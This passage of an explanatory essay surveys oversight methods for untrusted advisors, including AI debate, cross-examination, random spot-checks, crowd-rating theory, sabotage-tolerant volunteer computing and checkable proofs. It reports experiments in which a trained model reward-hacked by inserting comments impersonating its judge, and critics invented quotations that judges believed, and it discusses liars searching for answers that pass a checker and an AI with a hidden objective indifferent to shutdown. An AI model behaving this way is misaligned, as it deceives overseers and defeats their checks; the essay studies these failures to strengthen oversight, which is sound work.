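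Cross-examination lets the opponent question a copy of the debater from earlier in the debate, before it knew which part the opponent would challenge. The opponent asks whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If the copy says yes, the opponent challenges the addition, since 5 counts in both parts. If the copy says no, the opponent challenges the second part, which then contains only 7. If copies give different answers, the opponent shows the contradiction to the judge.

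Like Sam, the copies have to answer without knowing the rest of the conversation, so the debater has to settle every detail of its argument in advance, even if the whole argument is far too long for the judge to read. In refereed disputes about a computation, hashes serve the same purpose by fixing every intermediate state. In theory, cross-examination extends what debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, and it still works with a human judge.

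Debate does need debaters who compete. In the colouring test, the asker draws its questions at random, and no advisor has to help it. In a debate, the opponent chooses the question, and to choose well it has to know where the argument fails. If both debaters wanted the judge to believe there were five primes, neither would ask about the number 5. The theory also assumes that the debaters are copies of one another, so that the honest one can predict how the dishonest one will answer.

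The OpenAI researchers had doubts about how this would work in training. A debater would do best by surprising its opponent while staying consistent with its own copies. Since the opponent is also a copy, these aims conflict, and training might never stabilize. Cross-examination also doesn't solve the problem of arguments so long or confusing that neither debater can find the flaw.

### What each procedure can settle

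The table compares these procedures with certificates, refereed disputes and refereed games. In a refereed game, the asker questions an honest advisor and a dishonest one privately. All the results except those for refereed disputes allow the advisors unlimited computing power.

| Procedure | Honest advisors needed for soundness | Honest advisors needed for completeness | May the advisors communicate? | What it can settle |
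|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate | 0 | 1 | Yes | Claims with a proof short enough to read (NP) |
| Refereed dispute over a computation | 1 | 1 | Yes | Any computation that an advisor can feasibly run (P) |
| Interactive proof with one advisor | 0 | 1 | Only one advisor | Anything a computer can solve with moderate memory, given a formula (PSPACE) |
| Open debate, or Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz's model | 1 | 1 | Yes | The same problems, even with a human judge (PSPACE) |
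| Refereed game | 1 | 1 | No | Anything a computer can solve in exponential time (EXP) |
| Two separated advisors | 0 | 2 | No | Claims whose proof may be exponentially long (NEXP) |
| Debate with cross-examination | 1 | 1 | Debaters yes, copies no | The same claims, even with a human judge (NEXP) |
| Two separated advisors, paid jointly | 0, if both care only about the pay | 0, on the same condition | No | The same claims, their denials and some further problems |

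Harder problems don't always need more honest advisors. Two dishonest advisors who are kept apart can establish claims that an open debate with one honest debater probably can't. If the asker has a formula and the advisors want to prove something true, keeping them apart helps more than having an honest one. The asker needs the honest debater if the answer depends on human judgement or if an advisor wants to block the truth.

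### Human judgement without a debate

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) point out that real debaters may differ in ability, lack the right incentives or both be dishonest. They look for a way to rely on a single advisor, honest or not, when a computation consults human judgement or a large database. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no such method works for every computation. For example, if the result depends on every one of a million judgements being right, the asker has to check them all.

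One case where it can work is a robust computation, whose result stays the same even if a small fraction ε of the judgements are wrong. In the most efficient version, the procedure goes roughly as follows:

1. The advisor runs the computation, lists every judgement it used and sends the asker a hash of the list.
2. It proves, with a cryptographic certificate, that the computation gives the claimed result if the listed judgements are right.
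3. The asker picks 2/ε entries at random, has the advisor reveal them and checks them with a human.

If ε is 1%, the asker checks 200 judgements, whether the list contains ten thousand or ten million. If no more than 1% of the judgements are wrong, the result is still right. If more are wrong, the sample misses all of them with probability at most 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Checking 600 reduces this to 0.2%. This version assumes that the advisor can't break the cryptography. Other versions drop that assumption but give the asker more work.

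Many tasks aren't robust, including one of Chen, Kalai and Xi's examples, judging a long legal contract that is acceptable only if every passage is. One false judgement about a bad passage can change the verdict. The redundancy they suggest, such as asking several people and taking the majority answer, doesn't help much here. Suppose the contract has 1,000 passages and five people judge each one. Even if all five see that a passage is bad, a liar can hide it by changing three of the 5,000 judgements. The computation tolerates only two wrong judgements, so ε is 0.04% and the asker has to check 2/0.0004, or 5,000, judgements, which saves nothing. Robustness is more plausible when the result is an average over many judgements.

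The other case Chen, Kalai and Xi cover is an oracle whose answers follow a low-degree polynomial, a formula with only fairly small powers. As with the liar's false formulas about the program's settings, two different formulas of this kind rarely agree at a random point, so the asker needs to consult the oracle only once. Any database can be converted into this form, but a single converted value may depend on every entry, so the asker needs someone it trusts to supply that value. Nobody knows how to convert a person's judgement into this form.

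Both procedures also require the asker to have a description of the computation, even if the asker can't run it. Chen, Kalai and Xi leave open how to handle tasks that the asker doesn't know how to perform. They haven't yet tested their procedures in experiments or established which realistic tasks are robust.

### Learning which questions to ask

Theorists worked out the questions for all these procedures in advance. Hammond and Adam-Day instead train a neural network to question the advisors, using examples with known answers. They treat the exchange as a game in which the asker tries to minimise its worst-case errors and the advisors try to get everything accepted. The asker commits to a strategy first, and the advisors then choose their best response. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that the approximate equilibria of this game are exactly the valid proof systems, both for one advisor and for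 two separated ones. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find such an equilibrium.

In Hammond and Adam-Day's first experiment, small neural networks had to decide whether two graphs of about ten points had the same layout. An asker with one advisor learned to recognise matching graphs almost perfectly, and neither debate nor two separated advisors improved on this. They explain that the task has a simple solution with one advisor, in which the asker picks a point in one graph and requests the matching point in the other. That strategy is harder to learn with several advisors.

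Their second experiment used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the advisor and the weaker GPT-4o-mini as the asker. The asker had to decide whether a Python program met its specification. Half the programs contained a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. Either one advisor or two separated advisors improved accuracy by around 11% over an asker trained alone, more than the other methods did. The asker with two separated advisors also had the smallest share of programs it judged wrongly in all ten attempts.

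This ranking depended on the training method. When Hammond and Adam-Day changed the training to stop askers from rejecting too many programs, the asker working alone became much more accurate, and debate did particularly well at avoiding programs that the asker always got wrong. The results don't show that separated advisors are generally better than debaters. Short programs may also be too easy a test, since the theoretical advantage concerns proofs too long to read. Hammond and Adam-Day warn that the method doesn't guarantee safety. It also trains the advisor partly to mislead the asker, which could make the advisor better at manipulating people.

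## How much does checking a small sample buy?

Chen, Kalai and Xi's asker checks 200 judgements out of what may be millions. An asker whose checks are reliable but expensive, such as laboratory tests of proteins, can likewise check a random sample of the answers in ordinary advice and accept the rest if the sample contains no errors.

If a fraction q of the answers is false and the asker checks k of them at random, the chance that it finds at least one false answer is

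1 − (1 − q)^k.

If 5% of the answers are false, 59 checks find at least one false answer with 95% probability, whether there are ten thousand answers or ten billion. If only one answer in 10,000 is false, the same 59 checks find one with 0.6% probability. Reaching 95% then takes about 30,000 checks in a very large batch, or 9,500 in a batch of 10,000 with one false answer.

Suppose a liar chooses to lie in a fraction q of its answers, and the asker checks k answers and rejects the whole batch if it finds an error. Accepted false answers then make up q × (1 − q)^k of all answers on average. Lying more often also gets more batches rejected, so with 59 checks the liar does best by lying once in 60 answers. It then escapes detection 37% of the time, and accepted false answers average 0.6% of all answers.

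This limit on the average helps little if one answer matters more than all the others, because a liar who tells the truth 9,999 times and lies once goes undetected 99.4% of the time. The asker must also wait until it has the answers before making its random choice, as in Freivalds's test of a matrix product.

### Choosing between groups of raters

The two groups of film critics gave equally consistent ratings, so the asker could not tell which group was honest without watching a film. Steinhardt and colleagues build a method on this. If a fraction a of the raters is honest, those raters roughly agree with each other and form a group. At most 1/a separate groups of that size can exist. With an honest share of 10%, the liars can form at most nine decoy groups, however large the crowd is. The asker can then use a few ratings of its own to choose between at most ten candidates.

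The sampling formula gives a rough idea of how few checks are needed. Suppose the honest raters are always right, and the asker wants to avoid any group that is wrong about 5% or more of the items. A decoy group that is wrong this often has at most about a 0.5% chance of passing 102 random checks, so the chance that any of the nine decoys passes is below 5%. Ruling out a single decoy with the same confidence takes 59 checks, so having nine decoys instead of one less than doubles the number of checks.

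Real raters are harder to sort into groups. Each rates only a small part of a large collection, so two raters usually have no items in common and the asker can't compare them directly. Steinhardt and colleagues estimate a complete table of which items each rater would place at the top. The honest raters' rows should be nearly identical, which gives the table a simple structure, so their method looks for a table that has this structure and fits the available ratings. The asker then rates a random sample of items, finds the rows that agree best with its own ratings, and averages them.

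Every rater gets the same number of top places in the table. Without this rule, a spammer who gave top marks to half the items would have more influence than an honest rater who gave them to one in ten. Honest raters may be harsher or more lenient than the asker, as long as they put the items in roughly the same order. But they must make their mistakes independently, and the language models in Kohli's panel did not.

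The main theorem concerns n raters and n items, each with a quality between 0 and 1. The asker wants the best fraction b of the items and will tolerate a loss of ε in their average quality. The method succeeds with 99% probability if

- each rater rates about 1/(b × a³ × ε⁴) items, and
- the asker rates about log(1/(a × b × ε)) / (b × ε²) items.

The number of items each person rates doesn't depend on n. If a, b and ε are all 0.1, the asker rates about 7,000 items and each rater rates 100 million, ignoring constant factors that the theorem doesn't specify. 7,000 is a tiny sample of a billion items, but a rater who spent ten seconds on each of 100 million items would need more than 30 years of continuous work.

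Steinhardt and colleagues think better methods could reduce the raters' work. They show that the asker's work is already close to the minimum, which for these values is about 1,000 ratings, again ignoring constant factors. In principle, any fraction of honest raters above zero is enough, but when that fraction falls to a tenth of its former size, the theorem requires a thousand times as much work from each rater. The guarantee also covers only average quality. A group of liars that copies the honest raters on every item but one will pass almost any sample.

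### How small can the honest share be?

Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant gave the name semi-verified learning to the general problem of combining a large amount of untrusted data with a little that the asker has verified. Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, ask how small the honest share can be if the crowd can be as large as necessary. In their model each rater answers r yes/no questions, picked at random from a long list, and an honest rater gets each one right with probability p. The asker checks some answers itself. It can then recover nearly all the true answers if the honest share is greater than

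1/(2p)^r.

With one question per rater, the share of honest raters must exceed 1/(2p), the same threshold as for a simple majority vote. Each additional question per rater lowers this threshold. With ten questions per rater, just over 1/1,024 of raters must be honest if honest raters never err, and about 1/110 if honest raters are right 80% of the time.

An example with two questions per rater shows why. Suppose the true answer to every question is yes, and 30% of the raters are honest. Of the raters who see any given pair of questions, 30% therefore answer yes–yes. The liars can arrange for another 30% to answer no–no, 20% yes–no and 20% no–yes. The asker knows that more than a quarter of the raters are honest, so it can rule out yes–no and no–yes, because only 20% gave each. Any two questions must therefore have the same answer, so the answers are either all yes or all no, and the asker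 can find out which by checking one. If only a quarter of the raters were honest, the liars could make all four combinations equally common, and the replies would contain no information.

To apply this reasoning to every possible set of r questions, the asker needs enough raters for each set. The size of the crowd grows roughly as the number of questions to the power r. For a list of 1,000 questions and honest raters who never err, this gives:

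| Questions per rater | Honest share needed | Approximate number of raters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | more than 1/2 | a thousand |
| 2 | more than 1/4 | a million |
| 3 | more than 1/8 | a billion |
| 10 | more than 1/1,024 | 10³⁰ |

The number of checks doesn't depend on the length of the list, but it can still be large. For ten questions per rater, a tolerated error of 10% and 95% confidence, the formula for Meister and Valiant's fast algorithm gives about 31 million checks before constant factors. They also describe an approach that would need only a few hundred, but its computing time seems to grow as fast as the crowd.

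They also show that some errors may remain. Suppose the replies establish only that at most one answer on the list is "no". That answer could be anywhere on the list, so the asker has no real chance of finding it without checking a sizeable fraction of the answers.

A crowd of realistic size is enough if the answers follow a rule that a computer can learn from examples. *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Zeng and Shen, 2023) gives a method for this case that still works when, say, 80% of the raters are liars. Suppose the other 20% are each wrong about any example at most 1% of the time. The liars and the honest raters who err then make up at most 80.2% of the crowd, so the asker can trust any answer on which more than 80.2% agree. Where fewer agree, the asker checks the example and drops everyone who got it wrong. This removes more than half the crowd if the majority was wrong and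 at least about a fifth if it was right, and nearly all of those removed are liars. The liars must either let the true answer pass or be removed, so the asker needs only a limited number of checks, however many examples the crowd labels.

The asker doesn't need to know whether the raters it drops were lying or mistaken. Zeng and Shen mention a survey in which more than 60% of respondents confidently but wrongly agreed that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. But the theorem requires the honest raters to be very accurate, because the asker also drops them when they err. If 20% of the raters are honest, their error rate must be below 1.25%.

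### Deterring a liar

Random checks can also discourage an advisor from lying in the first place. Compared with telling the truth, suppose the advisor gains g from a lie that gets through and loses L from one that the asker catches. If the asker checks each answer with probability x, a lie earns the advisor (1 − x) × g − x × L on average. Lying doesn't pay if

x > g/(g + L).

For example, a worker receives $10 for a job that costs $4 to do. Making up an answer saves the $4, but if the asker catches it, the worker gets nothing and loses the $6 that honest work would have earned. The asker therefore has to check more than 4/(4 + 6), or 40%, of the answers. If the worker would also lose a hundred future jobs with the same profit, the loss L rises to $606, and checking 0.7% of the answers is enough. A deposit that the worker forfeits when caught has the same effect.

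This calculation assumes that the asker catches the lie before the liar benefits from it. If the liar keeps the gain g either way and suffers a penalty L only when caught, the audit rate has to exceed g/L to deter the lie. When the gain is larger than the penalty, even checking every answer afterwards won't deter it.

Some advisors have very little to lose. A worker on its last job has no future income at stake, and neither does one that can come back under another name. If L is close to zero, the asker has to check nearly everything. The same is true if the gain from lying is very large. Someone who could steal $1 billion by lying, and would forfeit a $7 million deposit if caught, is deterred only by an audit rate above 99.3%. An AI system with a hidden objective might consider shutdown no worse than never achieving that objective. L would then be zero, and no audit rate short of 100% would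 deter it.

### Spot-checks and votes in volunteer computing

Projects that run on volunteers' computers have little control over the volunteers, who are mostly anonymous and unpaid. *Volunteer Computing* (Sarmenta, 2001) compares two ways of protecting such a project from saboteurs. The project can hold a vote, giving each job to several computers until a fixed number of them return the same result. Or it can spot-check, mixing in jobs whose answers it already knows or will verify later. If a computer fails a spot-check, the project bans it and discards all the results that computer has submitted.

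Suppose 20% of the computers belong to saboteurs, who all give the same wrong answer when they falsify a job. If the project waits for six matching results, it does about 7.5 times the original work and still accepts wrong answers to 1.2% of the jobs. If it instead makes one job in ten a spot-check, it adds about 11% to the work, not counting the work of redoing results it discards. When each computer does 100 jobs, at most 0.9% of the accepted results are wrong on average, whatever fraction of their jobs the saboteurs falsify.

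Voting is better when saboteurs are rare and the project can tolerate almost no errors. If 1% of the computers are saboteurs, waiting for two matching results leaves 0.03% of the answers wrong, and waiting for three leaves 0.001%. A few wrong pixels in a picture do no harm, but a chain of 1,000 jobs in which any error ruins the outcome needs an error rate of about 0.001% to have a 99% chance of success.

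Spot-checks limit how many false results a saboteur can get away with. A saboteur who falsifies ten jobs escapes with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so about 3.5 false results get through on average. Falsifying more or fewer jobs doesn't increase this average. Sarmenta derives a general limit of about 3.7 false results per saboteur, regardless of batch size. A larger batch therefore lowers the share of results that are false but doesn't eliminate them, and a saboteur who falsifies only one job still has a 90% chance of success.

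A spot-checking project doesn't need an honest majority. If f is the fraction of saboteurs, c is the fraction of jobs that are spot-checks and n is the number of jobs each computer does, Sarmenta's bound on the average error rate is

f/(1 − f) × 1/(2.718 × c × n).

If 90% of the computers are saboteurs, one job in ten is a spot-check, and each computer does 1,000 jobs, the error rate is at most 3.3%. Voting would fail completely with that many saboteurs. Silaghi et al. instead look for colluding volunteers by the pattern of their votes, and report success in simulations where most machines are honest.

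The bound relies on the ban, which a saboteur can avoid by doing one job, falsifying it, leaving before anyone checks and returning under a new name. If the saboteurs in the 20% example do only ten jobs under each name, the bound on the error rate is about 20%, so the spot-checks guarantee no improvement. Sarmenta suggests making newcomers wait until the next batch, which removes the advantage of leaving early but wastes honest volunteers' time when batches are long.

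Test jobs also work only if saboteurs can't recognise them. In a search for the key to a code, almost every honest report is "not here", so a saboteur can send that report without doing any work. Only a job that contains a known key would expose the saboteur. Such jobs are scarce, and saboteurs can learn to recognise them when they are reused. But anyone can quickly test a reported key, so the project can rely on that check instead. If no volunteer finds the key, the project hands out all the jobs again at random. On average, finding the key takes 1/(1 − f) passes, or two if half the computers belong to saboteurs.

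Sarmenta gets the best results by combining votes and spot-checks. A project that expects up to 20% of its computers to be saboteurs starts by giving each computer a credibility of 80%. After a computer has passed k spot-checks, its credibility is 1 − 0.2/k, or 96.7% after six. If two computers that have each passed six spot-checks return the same result and no other computer returns a different one, that result is about 99.9% likely to be right. The project stops repeating a job once its result is credible enough, so it may accept a result from a computer that has passed many spot-checks without giving the job to a second one.

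Sarmenta tested this in *Studying Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms through Web-based Parallel Parametric Analysis and Monte Carlo Simulation*, using a simulated network of 200 computers and ten batches of 10,000 jobs. With 20% saboteurs, the combined method reached an error rate of one in a million and took about three times as long as an unprotected computation. By extrapolation, voting alone would have taken more than 32 times as long.

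The simulated saboteurs each cheated at random, at a constant rate. A cleverer saboteur could work honestly until its credibility was high and then start to lie. To counter this, Sarmenta suggests giving less credibility to results that arrive later in a batch. This makes the strategy less rewarding, but it also makes the project repeat more of the honest computers' work.

### Proofs in which every error spreads

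A single wrong step in a million can invalidate a mathematical proof, and checking a small sample of steps will almost certainly miss it. In *Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time*, Babai, Fortnow and colleagues (1991) found a way to rewrite any formal proof so that a single error affects a large part of the text. Such proofs are now called probabilistically checkable.

The rewriting uses an error-correcting code. Suppose the text to encode is two numbers, 3 and 5. The line 2x + 3 has the value 3 at x = 0 and 5 at x = 1. The advisor writes down the line's value at every whole number from 0 to 100, keeping only the remainder after division by 101. If the second number were 6 instead of 5, the line would be 3x + 3, and 100 of the 101 entries would be different. For longer texts, Babai and colleagues use polynomials in several variables. Two different polynomials of this kind also differ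 at most of the points.

A dishonest advisor might submit a table whose entries don't lie on a line. The asker can test for this by picking three evenly spaced entries at random and checking that the outer two add up to twice the middle one. A table with only a few wrong entries may pass, but the asker can work out the correct values from the other entries.

The asker must also check that the encoded proof obeys the rules of logic. Babai and colleagues turn those rules into the claim that a very long sum equals zero. The asker tests this claim the same way it tested the total number of crashing combinations in an interactive proof, but looks up the intermediate formulas in the written proof. In the final version, a proof with even one wrong bit differs from every correct proof in more than 10% of its places.

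The asker's work grows only as a power of the logarithm of the proof's length. Babai and colleagues note that even the number of particles in the visible universe has a logarithm below 300. Their motivating examples include the classification of the finite simple groups, a proof of some 15,000 pages that probably no one person has checked in full. The rewritten proof can have length N^1.1 instead of N, for instance, which would make a proof of a billion symbols about eight times as long. By 1992 other theorists had reduced the bits that the asker must read to a constant number.

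As with any certificate, soundness needs no honest advisors and completeness needs one. The asker must also encode the theorem, or the advisor could submit a flawless proof of a slightly different statement and a small sample would not reveal the difference. The proof also has to stay fixed while the asker reads it. If the advisor computes each entry on request, the asker can enforce this by picking one of its questions at random and also asking it of a separate copy of the advisor, much as it asked Sam about one of Ida's colours.

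Ordinary advice has no encoding that works in this way. The method works for proofs because formal rules determine whether each step follows from earlier ones. Any supposed proof of a false theorem must break a rule somewhere, and the encoding spreads that violation across the text. An invented measurement in a safety report breaks no such rule. Changing one measurement would change much of the report's text under an error-correcting code, but the false version would be just as well formed, and the asker has no true version to compare it with. The asker can expose the invented measurement only by repeating it. If the report rests on 10,000 measurements, a random sample of 59 will include the invented one about 0.6% of the time.

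## What happens when the checker makes mistakes?

An asker who repeats a laboratory measurement can usually trust the result, but many other checks are less reliable. A reader may overlook a mistake in a report, and an AI model that grades another model's work may accept a wrong answer because it sounds right. When checks can fail in these ways, the number of dishonest advisors matters again.

Suppose a check passes wrong answers 1% of the time. If one dishonest advisor submits a wrong answer, the asker has a 1% risk of accepting it. If a hundred dishonest advisors each submit one, and the check errs independently on each, at least one gets through with probability

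1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰,

which is about 63%. To keep this risk under 5%, the asker needs a false-acceptance rate of about 0.05%. For a thousand wrong submissions, it needs about 0.005%. Someone checking a matrix product can reach such rates by adding a few rounds to Freivalds's test. Someone who relies on careful reading can't.

The asker can recover some protection by checking every answer and then taking a vote among those that pass. Suppose right answers always pass, wrong ones pass with probability δ, and a share s of a large panel is honest and never mistaken. Right answers then outnumber wrong ones among those that pass if s is greater than (1 − s) × δ, which means

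s > δ/(1 + δ).

A check that passes everything has a false-acceptance rate δ of 1, so the threshold for the share of honest advisors is one half, as in an ordinary vote. If δ is 20%, a little over a sixth of the advisors must be honest, and if δ is 1%, about one in a hundred must be. If the check also rejects some right answers and passes only a fraction c of them, the threshold is δ/(c + δ). For example, the threshold is a fifth when δ is 20% and c is 80%.

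These figures assume that the checker's errors are independent. Checking everything twice would reduce a 1% error rate to 0.01% if the second check were independent of the first, but a reader who overlooks a subtle flaw once will probably overlook it again. If all the liars submit the same wrong answer and the checker consistently misses its flaw, every copy passes, and the honest advisors again need a majority.

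### Answers chosen because they pass

A checker with a false-acceptance rate of 1% may err at random, as Freivalds's test does, or it may always accept the same one in a hundred wrong answers and always reject the rest. If the errors are random, a liar can't know in advance whether a wrong answer will pass. If they are systematic, a liar with a copy of the checker can test 300 wrong answers and submit one that passes. The chance that at least one will pass is 95%, the same as if 300 dishonest advisors each submitted one untested answer. The asker may have measured a false-acceptance rate of 1% on ordinary mistakes, but the rate against this liar is 95%.

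Training an AI system can amount to the same kind of search, even if nobody intends it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Google DeepMind in which a model was trained on competition-style mathematics problems and rewarded whenever a weaker model judged its answer correct. Its accuracy rose at first, then fell while its rewards kept rising. The model had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. At 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained such comments, and by 60% almost all did. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

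The judge did not change during the experiment, but its verdicts became less reliable because training had selected for answers that it would wrongly accept. Researchers call this reward hacking.

### Debates before a fallible judge

A judge who misses errors might do better with a second advisor who argues for the opposite answer. Researchers have tested this by comparing debate with "consultancy", in which a single advisor argues for one answer and the judge can usually ask it questions. In most of these experiments, the single advisor has to defend the wrong answer half the time.

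In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges answered hard questions about science-fiction stories that they weren't allowed to read. The advisors, mostly student debaters from New York University, had read the stories. In 91% of the debates, the judges started out between 45% and 55% confident in either answer. They chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after hearing a single advisor. Debates were also about a third shorter than sessions with a single advisor. But when GPT-4 replaced the human advisors, debate had no advantage.

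*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports better results from AI debaters on the same kind of question. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after hearing a single advisor and 60% without help. For AI judges the figures were 76%, 54% and 48%. The researchers also had the advisors write several versions of each argument and kept the one that another model rated most persuasive. This made judges less accurate with a single advisor but more accurate in debates, because there it helped the debater with the right answer more than the opponent.

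In both experiments, the judges had a partial check. Software marked a quotation as genuine if it matched the story word for word, so debaters could not pass off invented lines, but they could still leave out the next line. Suppose the question is whether a captain trusts her pilot, and the dishonest debater quotes her as saying "I trust you completely." The quotation is genuine, but in the next sentence she hides the ship's keys from him. An opponent can quote that sentence, and the software will confirm it too. A dishonest advisor with no opponent won't mention the keys. Michael and colleagues traced 52% of the errors in their human consultancies to advisors who obscured the relevant evidence.

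These experiments partly measure how well a debate conveys evidence that the judge can't see. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), its judges were also less accurate with a single advisor than with a debate. But when the judges had the same information as the debaters, they did not consistently do better with a debate than alone, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026).

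*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests when debate helps such judges. In the experiments, weaker models judged whether stronger ones had solved programming problems and visual puzzles. One advisor proposed a solution, and a critic could agree or disagree with it. Neither had to defend an answer it judged to be wrong, so comparing debate with a single advisor was fairer than in the earlier experiments. The judge could see the whole problem, so there was no hidden text to quote.

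Adding the critic raised the judge's macro-F1 score, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, by 7 to 16 points in three of the five model pairings. It made no clear difference in the other two. In the three pairings that improved, the judge's false-acceptance rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Further rounds of argument after the first critique changed little.

In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising right answers, and the judge did less of its own checking when it had a critic. In a sample of correct verdicts from one of these judges, gpt-oss-20B, the judge had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic and 16% to 31% with one. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but an asker can check for both problems before relying on a debate.

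Carro and colleagues studied people with mistaken beliefs. Their judges chose between two statements about a scientific or technological development, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the topic. The debaters had three turns of up to 100 words and no verified quotations. The table compares the results with those for the stories. It lists two unaided figures where the debates and the consultancies used different groups of people or separate runs of a model.

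| Task | Judges | After a debate | After a single advisor | Without help | Verified quotations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden stories (2023) | People | 84% | 74% | About 50% | Yes |
| Hidden stories (2024) | People | 88% | 78% | 60% | Yes |
| Hidden stories (2024) | AI models | 76% | 54% | 48% | Yes |
| Science and technology (2026) | People | 58% | 49% | 41% (debate), 51% (single advisor) | No |
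| Science and technology (2026) | Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 77% | 85% (debate), 84% (single advisor) | No |
| Science and technology (2026) | GPT-5.2 | 90% | Not tested | 85% | No |

Debate clearly helped the people in the 2026 experiment, but 42% of their verdicts were still wrong. It also helped GPT-5.2. Claude Sonnet 4 did worse after a debate than before, though that could be due to chance. With no text for the debaters to quote, the judges had to rely almost entirely on the debaters' claims. But the lower scores don't show how much verified quotations matter, because the questions were different and Khan and colleagues had trained and selected their judges.

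Style also affects verdicts. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) showed 369 people AI-written debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side argued in a style designed to exploit a known bias in human judgement. On average, this moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the style had swayed at least one AI judge, so these arguments too were selected because they worked.

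Kenton and colleagues reduced the reward hacking in their training experiment by adding a critic that earned more when the judge rejected the answer. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's accuracy reached 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the reward depended on the true answer. But this worked only with a word limit. Without one, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, even against correct solutions.

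They then weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length. The critic began inventing quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. Software like that used in the story experiments could have caught the fake quotations. Letting the first model reply to the critic helped.

In another test, the critic was trained using the correct answers. It soon learned to recognise wrong solutions but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the right verdict. An honest advisor can therefore lose a debate even when it knows the right answer.

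Oversight is less likely to succeed when the gap in ability is larger. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels and colleagues compared four kinds of contest between a weaker overseer and a stronger system. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate had the highest success rate for a given gap, but success rates fell in all four as the stronger system improved.

In a refereed dispute about a computation, the honest advisor always wins, so it can defeat any number of liars. A judge who is right 88% of the time, the best human result in the table, can let a liar win. In a knockout tournament of a thousand answers, only one of them right, the right answer has to win ten debates in a row. Its chance of doing so is 0.88¹⁰, or about 28%. With five independent judges voting on each debate, that chance would rise to about 87%. Real judges share many of their biases, so the actual improvement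 would be smaller.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Even a perfect judge can't settle a debate when a dishonest advisor gives a long argument and the honest advisor can tell that its conclusion is wrong but can't find the mistake. This is called the obfuscated-arguments problem.

Suppose N is a very large number with exactly two prime factors, and Otto claims that it is prime. He splits his claim in two, saying that no factor lies in the lower half of the range up to the square root of N, and none in the upper half. Nora knows from a test based on Fermat's discovery that N isn't prime, but she doesn't know the factors, so she can't tell which of Otto's two claims is false. She has to guess, and guess again each time Otto splits the claim she chose. After 40 splits, her chance of having followed the false claim every time is about one in a trillion. Otto can do this without knowing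 where the factor is.

In this example, Nora could show the judge her own test instead. On a messier question, she might have good reason to think a plan is dangerous but be unable to find the mistake in a thousand-step argument that it is safe. The judge can't take her word that there is a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest advisor could say the same about a sound argument. Cross-examination doesn't help if copies of Otto can all answer consistently without knowing where the mistake is.

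Nora didn't have this problem in the refereed dispute because she had done the same computation as Otto. An obfuscated argument contains steps she hasn't worked through and perhaps can't. One honest advisor is then no longer enough, and adding more doesn't help unless at least one of them can find the flaw.

People also miss flaws for simpler reasons. In 46% of the wrong verdicts in Michael and colleagues' human debates, the debater with the right answer had overlooked an important argument or piece of evidence. Michael and colleagues expect more skilled debaters to make fewer of these mistakes. Skill may not be enough against an obfuscated argument, because finding its flaw can be as hard as factoring a giant number.

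### Two kinds of debate that limit the problem

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024; first released in 2023) restricts the arguments debaters may use. Roughly, one debater writes out its reasoning step by step, the other looks for a false step, and a person judges the disputed step. If solving the problem takes T steps, the honest debater needs time proportional to about T × log T, whereas earlier theory allowed it unlimited time. The number of human judgements stays the same however large T is, and the guarantee holds even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power.

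One example is a long legal contract written by an AI system, in which a single misplaced comma could cost millions. Nobody has time to read every contract in full during training. In a doubly-efficient debate, a person would read only a small, fixed number of sentences, however long the contract is.

The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The debaters can write out their reasoning in steps that people could check, given enough time.
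- They can accurately predict how a person would judge each step.
- Human judgement of a step defines what is correct.

If the first two assumptions hold, Nora can go through Otto's argument and find the false step. Otto's argument about N violates them because his claims about large ranges of numbers can't feasibly be checked. The third assumption leaves no protection against mistakes that people make consistently. The theory allows for some random variation between human judgements, but according to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and colleagues showed in 2026 that systematic errors by the judge could let a dishonest debater win.

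In 2025 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate, in which the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. In outline, it works like this:

1. One debater, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims.
2. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each smaller claim is true.
3. The prover picks one of these claims and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
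4. They repeat the process on that claim until it is simple enough for a person to judge.

Suppose Otto is the prover and his argument consists of a thousand claims, all of which have to be true. Nora knows that one is false but not which. She can give each claim a 99.9% probability of being true. Her estimates then add up to one expected false claim, so the judge has no reason to accept Otto's conclusion. To beat her, Otto would have to pick a claim on which her estimate is clearly wrong. He can't do this reliably if he doesn't know where the flaw is either.

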